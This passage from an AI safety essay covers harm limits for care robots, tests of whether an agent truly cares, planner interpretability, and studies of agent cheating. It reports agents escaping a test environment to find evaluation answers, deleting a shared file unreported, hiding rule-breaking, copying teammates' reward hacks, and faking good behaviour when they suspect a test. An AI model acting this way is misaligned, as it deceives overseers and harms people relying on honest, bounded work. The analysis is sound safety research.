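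They also rank specifications, from none at all to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Between these extremes, engineers can write narrow rules by hand, or write rules in logic and use neural networks to recognise the things the rules mention. "Never drive into a person" would probably be a rule of the second kind, with a learned detector deciding what counts as a person. If the detector misses Otto under a blanket, a plan that drives into him can still be proved to follow the rule.

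The method looks most promising for narrow limits on equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would block one route to a catastrophe even if the planner gave no weight to human welfare, and its makers would need a list of pathogens instead of a theory of welfare. Their example of a household robot is less reassuring because its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", a requirement that nobody knows how to write.

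### Rules in plain language

Language models make such limits easier to impose, because they can apply a rule that nobody has formalised. When someone asked roboticists in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots, the answer was that the laws are in English, and "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, put rules written in English into a model's prompt. They call a set of rules a constitution, and had a model write many of them from pictures of imagined accidents. The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether the model's verdicts on instructions match those of human raters.

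They ran each test twice. The second time, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Agreement with people | With good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
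| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the model without rules, which had to answer a vaguer question, but it is still informative. Appealing to the idea of a good person worked best when the model's own sense of good was intact, while long, specific rules worked much better when it wasn't. Guardrails are meant for that second case, though the longest constitution ran to about 300,000 characters, which is more than most people would be willing to check.

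A language model wrote the amendments by looking for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human, so a robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. This permits the surgery, but it turns a prohibition back into a trade-off and leaves the robot to decide what counts as less harm. That may be why amending Asimov's laws made them weaker against a model with reversed values. Amendments did help most of the generated constitutions.

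Specific rules can also block harmless actions. In a live test, the model correctly refused to let someone cut a hand with a knife. It also refused to let someone cut a banana, because a rule protected fragile items, and an egg, because another rule protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana as a mistake and the egg as a moral question that people disagree about.

Models are better at recognising danger in text than at avoiding it in a scene. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues found in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) that the best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92 per cent of the time. But when models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight, they broke the limits in 39 to 75 per cent of cases.

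Newer systems do better. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a planner called RuleGraph blocked every attack in a 70-item benchmark, completed every legitimate task and refused none of 40 safe instructions. Seventy items are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 4 per cent. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), only four of six recent models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object with a real robot's arms.

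*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a sensible design in which a model reasons about what is appropriate and separate low-level systems prevent collisions. But even simple limits can be hard to guarantee. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when they detect a person nearby, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Are prohibitions easier to specify than welfare?

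There is a good case for hard limits that prohibit physical harm. The rival accounts of welfare agree that burns and broken bones are bad, and so do most people. In the car-racing experiment by Kazantzidis and colleagues, for example, the two raters disagreed far less often about danger than about anything else. An agent can also comply fully with a prohibition. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of a safety specification because it relieves the pressure to optimise. A robot that doesn't hit Vera can't improve on that, though it could always try to make her happier.

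The list is harder to write when it has to cover harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, with cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. One common definition says that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Deciding whether she is worse off requires an account of welfare, which is itself disputed. On the felt-experience account, secretly sedating Vera may not harm her. The definition also gives odd results when the same harm would have happened anyway. If a second robot would have scalded Otto had the first not done so, the first leaves him no worse off by scalding him, and so by this definition does not harm him.

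Designers can forbid particular events, such as contact above a certain force or bathwater above a certain temperature. These rules are precise, but they cover only the events someone thought of. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) similarly argues that safety systems that rely on expert-written rule libraries generalise poorly to open settings.

A planner also searches all the options the rules allow, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a strong one can over-optimise any measurable proxy for harm. Suppose Otto is in the corridor on his way to the garden, and the robot is trying to get past him. The designers have forbidden it to hit him or his wheelchair. The last column adds 5 to any plan that keeps him from the garden.

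| Plan | Permitted? | Task cost | With 5 added for stopping Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock the wheelchair aside | No | 2 | 7 |
| Trap him behind a laundry trolley | Yes | 3 | 8 |
| Lock him in his room | Yes | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Tell him the garden is closed | Yes | 4 | 9 |
| Wait for him to pass | Yes | 7.5 | 7.5 |

With only the prohibition, the robot uses the trolley. If the designers forbid that, it locks Otto in, and if they forbid that too, it lies. They need a rule for every bad plan that has a lower cost than waiting, and a better planner will find more such plans. With only the added cost term, the robot knocks the wheelchair aside. With both, it waits. The prohibition works here because the robot already gives some weight to what Otto wants, so the best permitted plan is decent.

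Limits, like side-effect penalties, don't make an agent help. In SafeDreamer's tests, a robot that stayed where it started would have had a perfect safety record.

Asimov tried to close this gap by also forbidding a robot to allow harm through inaction. That clause creates an enormous duty, because there is always someone the robot could be protecting. A narrower rule is easier to write, such as a limit on how long a resident in distress may wait for attention. But duties to help conflict more often than prohibitions, which a robot can usually satisfy by standing still. If Vera and Otto both start choking, the robot may have no permitted plan. SafeDreamer would then choose the plan with the lowest safety cost, so the designers would have to decide how one resident's harm compares with another's after all.

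## What would show that an agent cares about people

Suppose a company gives the care robot some mixture of these drives and limits, and for a year it looks after Vera and Otto without an accident or a complaint. The record might be good because their welfare itself counts in the robot's cost, or because complaints do. A robot that is kind only as a means to something else will stop being kind when kindness no longer serves that end, so the company has reason to find out why its robot behaves well.

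Watching more good nights won't settle this. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. If both robots would look in on Otto every ordinary night, seeing 365 such nights doesn't change the odds.

### Four tests

Checking a robot's ordinary conduct is useful because it exposes robots that are clumsy or openly harmful. Stronger tests change the situation until a robot that cares about people would act differently from one that only appears to.

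A test can use unfamiliar situations to separate things that always went together in training, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. Engineers might introduce one resident who thanks the robot while in pain and another who grumbles while comfortable. A robot whose critic has learned to avoid complaints will attend to the comfortable resident. But a self-interested robot with a good world model may pass, because it can predict what the staff would punish in a situation it has never encountered.

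A harder test is one where the robot must give up a lot to help and neglect is very hard to detect. The most direct test is to remove the social term from the robot's cost and see what changes.

Suppose Otto is lying awake in discomfort and the robot could turn him over. As with the skipped night check, the robot helps if the expected penalty for neglect plus the weight it gives his discomfort exceeds the cost of helping. The table compares a prudent robot, which gives his discomfort a weight of 0, with a caring robot, which gives it a weight of 5.

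| Situation | Cost of helping | Expected penalty for neglect | Prudent robot | Caring robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night, staff nearby | 1 | 4 | Helps | Helps |
| Power cut, unfamiliar staff | 1 | 3 | Helps | Helps |
| Battery almost flat, nobody nearby | 3 | 0.5 | Leaves him | Helps |
| The same, with the social term removed | 3 | 0.5 | Leaves him | Leaves him |

Removing the term on an ordinary night would not change either robot's behavior, since the penalty alone is enough to make it help. Engineers therefore have to remove the term in a situation where helping would not otherwise benefit the robot.

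They can also measure how much the robot cares by raising the cost of helping until it stops helping. The caring robot stops at a cost of 5.5. Subtracting the expected penalty of 0.5 leaves 5, the weight it gives to Otto's discomfort. A robot that did not help Otto at a cost of 3 might still care a little, because any weight below 2.5 would produce the same choice.

This method's weakness is that the robot acts on the penalty it expects, which may differ from the one the engineers arranged. Suppose the prudent robot thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the night is a test, and that the penalty for failing a test is 20. Its expected penalty is then 5, so it helps until the cost of helping reaches 5. Engineers who assumed an expected penalty of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the robot assigns a cost of 4.5 to Otto's discomfort, when it assigns none.

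The same suspicion makes repeated tests less informative. Suppose a caring robot passes the costly test 90 per cent of the time and a prudent one 20 per cent. If the two are equally likely at the start, three independent passes raise the chance that the robot cares to 99 per cent. If suspicion makes the prudent robot pass 80 per cent of the time, three passes raise that chance only to 59 per cent. Engineers can't leave the real Otto in discomfort to test the robot, so they would have to use simulations or actors, which a capable robot may recognise.

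Removal is more complicated when the agent has a critic. The small coupled agents had none, and cutting the link to the partner's distress ended their helping at once. LeCun's critic would keep predicting costs from Otto's discomfort for some time after the term that first produced them was deleted. Engineers would have to retrain the critic without that term, along with any reactive policy that copied the planner.

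Even a clean result only identifies what caused the behaviour. Removing the joy detector from a machine that was planning to drug the ward would also change its plans. That would show that the detector affected the plans, but not whether it tracked anyone's welfare.

### Reading the planner's reasons

If a planner has a separate cost, engineers might be able to run the removal test on its plans before it acts. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (Vendrov, 2022) argues that LeCun's design would make interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, much easier. The agent plans explicitly, using a world model that only predicts. If engineers can understand the predicted states, they can see what the agent is about to do and block any plan that includes a catastrophe.

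For the night when the battery is almost flat, the planner's record might look like this.

| Plan | Effort and battery | Expected complaint | Otto's discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Otto over | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Stay at the charger | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Without the discomfort column, the totals are 3 and 0.5, and the robot stays at the charger. Engineers could learn this by recalculating the totals, without leaving Otto awake or running a test that the robot might recognise.

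This depends on the columns measuring what their labels suggest. The discomfort figure comes from a trained network that takes a list of numbers as input, and commenters on Vendrov's essay doubted that anyone could interpret those numbers. One pointed out that the world model still consists of vectors produced by gradient descent, like any other network, and that people may not understand what the cost means in terms of those vectors. If most of the 5 comes from the critic, engineers would also have to find out which experiences the critic learned from.

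The parts also might not stay separate. Vendrov himself raises the possibility that the world model or the configurator might start to learn hidden policies, especially if engineers train everything together. For instance, if training adjusted the world model to lower the cost, the model might learn to predict that Otto is comfortable when he isn't, and the planner's record wouldn't reveal the error.

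Byrnes is moderately optimistic that a world model can remain just a world model, because engineers can tailor its structure and training to prediction. He is less optimistic about interpreting it, and would restate Vendrov's claim to say that this is "extraordinarily hard if not impossible in this approach" but even harder in other approaches. Both agree that explicit planning is easier to interpret than a network that maps observations straight to actions, but they disagree about whether the advantage is large enough to rely on.

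Vendrov also expects a sufficiently powerful agent to learn to model the checks and avoid them. He thinks most of the properties that matter for safety would emerge from interactions between the parts, so he would put much of the effort into simulations and adversarial tests after training. In that case, inspection would supplement the graded tests but could not replace them.

### A world model inside every capable agent

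Many agents have no separate world model to inspect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one can still be extracted if the agent is capable enough. The agent in their proof is given goals made up of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

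An algorithm can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, from the agent's choices alone. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways and see which it attempts. Suppose a robot is about to push a stiff door ten times. It can aim for the door to open more than r times, or at most r times. If it picks "more than" when r is 6 and "at most" when r is 7, it is acting as if the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

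The table gives the largest possible error when δ is 0.1, for an event with probability 1/2 and for one with probability 1/1,000.

| Depth of goals | Error when P is 0.5 | Error when P is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.0047 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.0015 |

Even at a depth of 1,001, the possible error for the rare event exceeds its probability. So an agent can be very capable without having learned much about rare harms, such as a fall that breaks a resident's hip.

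The proof also requires that the world have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, that the agent observe all of it, and that every state be reachable from every other. The last condition excludes irreversible changes such as death. Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. They construct an agent of this kind that is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

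In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents violated one of the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's conclusion may therefore remain reasonably accurate when agents don't meet all its assumptions, at least in small worlds.

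The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns what an agent predicts and has no bearing on what it wants. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from behaviour and a goal, which the experimenter supplies. If a robot could soothe Otto or hurt him on command, its behaviour would reveal the same model of him in both cases. They add that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan.

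An extracted model could still make the other tests more informative by distinguishing ignorance from indifference. If the robot leaves Otto lying in one position all night, it may not know that this causes pressure sores. But if its model gives sores a probability of 0.9, ignorance doesn't explain why it didn't move him.

### What today's agents show

Most AI agents now in use are language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further, partly by reinforcement learning. Their good behaviour has impressed some pessimists. In early 2026 Liron, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes that using the programming agent Claude Code had made him slightly more hopeful, because it worked through long tasks and then stopped to wait for the next command. He had expected that even making a cup of coffee might lead an agent to optimise everything it could.

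Byrnes replied that the powerful AI he fears would differ from language models in disposition, because it would get its abilities from reinforcement learning and planning, while language models, in his view, get theirs mostly by imitating people. In the discussion of his essay *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he describes a model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. When such a model is connected to tools, its prediction becomes an action that pursues a goal, but the goal comes from human writing. If he is right, such an agent may treat people decently because decent people wrote much of its training data, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a planner that minimises a cost would treat them.

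One reader objected that reinforcement learning might add very little information to a model and still change what matters most, its goals. Other information, such as the name of a bakery's best pastry, has no bearing on safety. Byrnes largely agreed, and said he couldn't work out from first principles how quickly such training would make a model less nice. As evidence that it hasn't yet transformed these models, he noted that people can still read most of their written reasoning.

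LeCun also thinks recent misbehaviour reveals little about the machines he wants to build, but for a different reason. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories don't understand basic cybersecurity. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Weak security explains how they got out, but not why they treated a break-in as an acceptable way to pass a test.

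Measurements of cheating help to assess both views. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

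| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Imitation alone is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the objection that later training shapes behavior looks right. The gap doesn't refute Byrnes's narrower point, because none of these models is a planner with a separate cost. It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's explanation, since the models behaved very differently in the same scenarios.

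By July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* presents this as a problem for anyone who needs to trust that a model will do what they intended. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five models tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of their cybersecurity runs, with 475 runs per model. The models didn't always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked, and reading their reasoning didn't expose every case. AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

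An agent's good conduct can also depend heavily on what its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70 per cent of those agents cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier work. A company that tested each robot by itself could miss this effect.

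These studies cover ordinary conduct and some unfamiliar situations. They count broken rules, which often hurt no one. A low rate of violations might reflect concern for others, a habit of obedience or an ability to recognise tests. Engineers can't find out which by removing a social term, because a language model has no separate part of that kind. High rates are easier to interpret. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

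### Carlsmith's lower standard

Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks people should learn from AIs' good behaviour as well as their bad behaviour. In an essay on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he complains that pessimists treat strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat its absence as evidence that alignment is easy. He accepts the book's claim that an AI's motives may be alien, but disputes that those motives need to be exactly right.

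His standard applies to dangerous inputs, which are situations in which an AI could "go rogue", for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power. The AI must reject those options on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, but not necessarily in every imaginable situation. It also doesn't need to share people's hopes for the distant future.

He compares this to recognising cats. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, particularly on pictures altered to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for everyday use. In the same way, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in odd cases. This AI is unsafe only if the two concepts differ in a dangerous situation that actually arises. Two honest people may also disagree about what counts as honest in far-fetched cases, and we don't usually conclude that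 one of them will lie to us.

Carlsmith observes that classifying an unfamiliar picture of a cat demands less accuracy than producing the most catlike image possible. A planner's task is closer to producing the image if it uses a learned concept of honesty as a cost term, and closer to classifying if it uses the concept as a constraint. Carlsmith thinks the two biggest problems for his approach are the loopholes that a constraint leaves open and the difficulty of giving the AI's scruples enough weight to restrain it without making it useless.

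He divides the work into four steps. Developers have to get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it isn't behaving well merely to mislead them, and make sure its good behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs. They also need instructions that would rule out rogue behaviour if the AI followed them. To study how behaviour carries over, he recommends a large programme of experiments that train an AI on one range of choices and test it on others.

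A rough calculation indicates how much evidence his standard might require. If an agent passes N independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Suppose it will meet 1,000 dangerous inputs a year, and people will accept a 1 per cent chance of any failure in that year. The failure rate must then be below one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean tests to show. If engineers restrict what the agent can reach and it meets only 100 dangerous inputs a year, about 30,000 tests are enough. Carlsmith considers such restrictions very important.

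The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the real situations and that the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that was faking would pass all 300,000 tests, so developers would need other evidence that it wasn't faking, perhaps from inspecting its reasoning. A safe test also can't include the first truly dangerous input.

Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of an AI go rogue on very strange inputs, people can use the many loyal copies to deal with them. That is plausible if the copies fail independently. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, however, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Copying a shortcut is very different from going rogue, but the result is a reason to test groups of agents as well as individuals. Carlsmith himself says that relying on alien drives to restrain an AI smarter than people seems extremely dangerous,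 and would want to move on from such a situation quickly.

His standard is also about safety rather than care. A robot could fully meet it by following instructions and never resisting the staff, even if it never noticed that Vera was thirsty and brought her water only when someone told it to.
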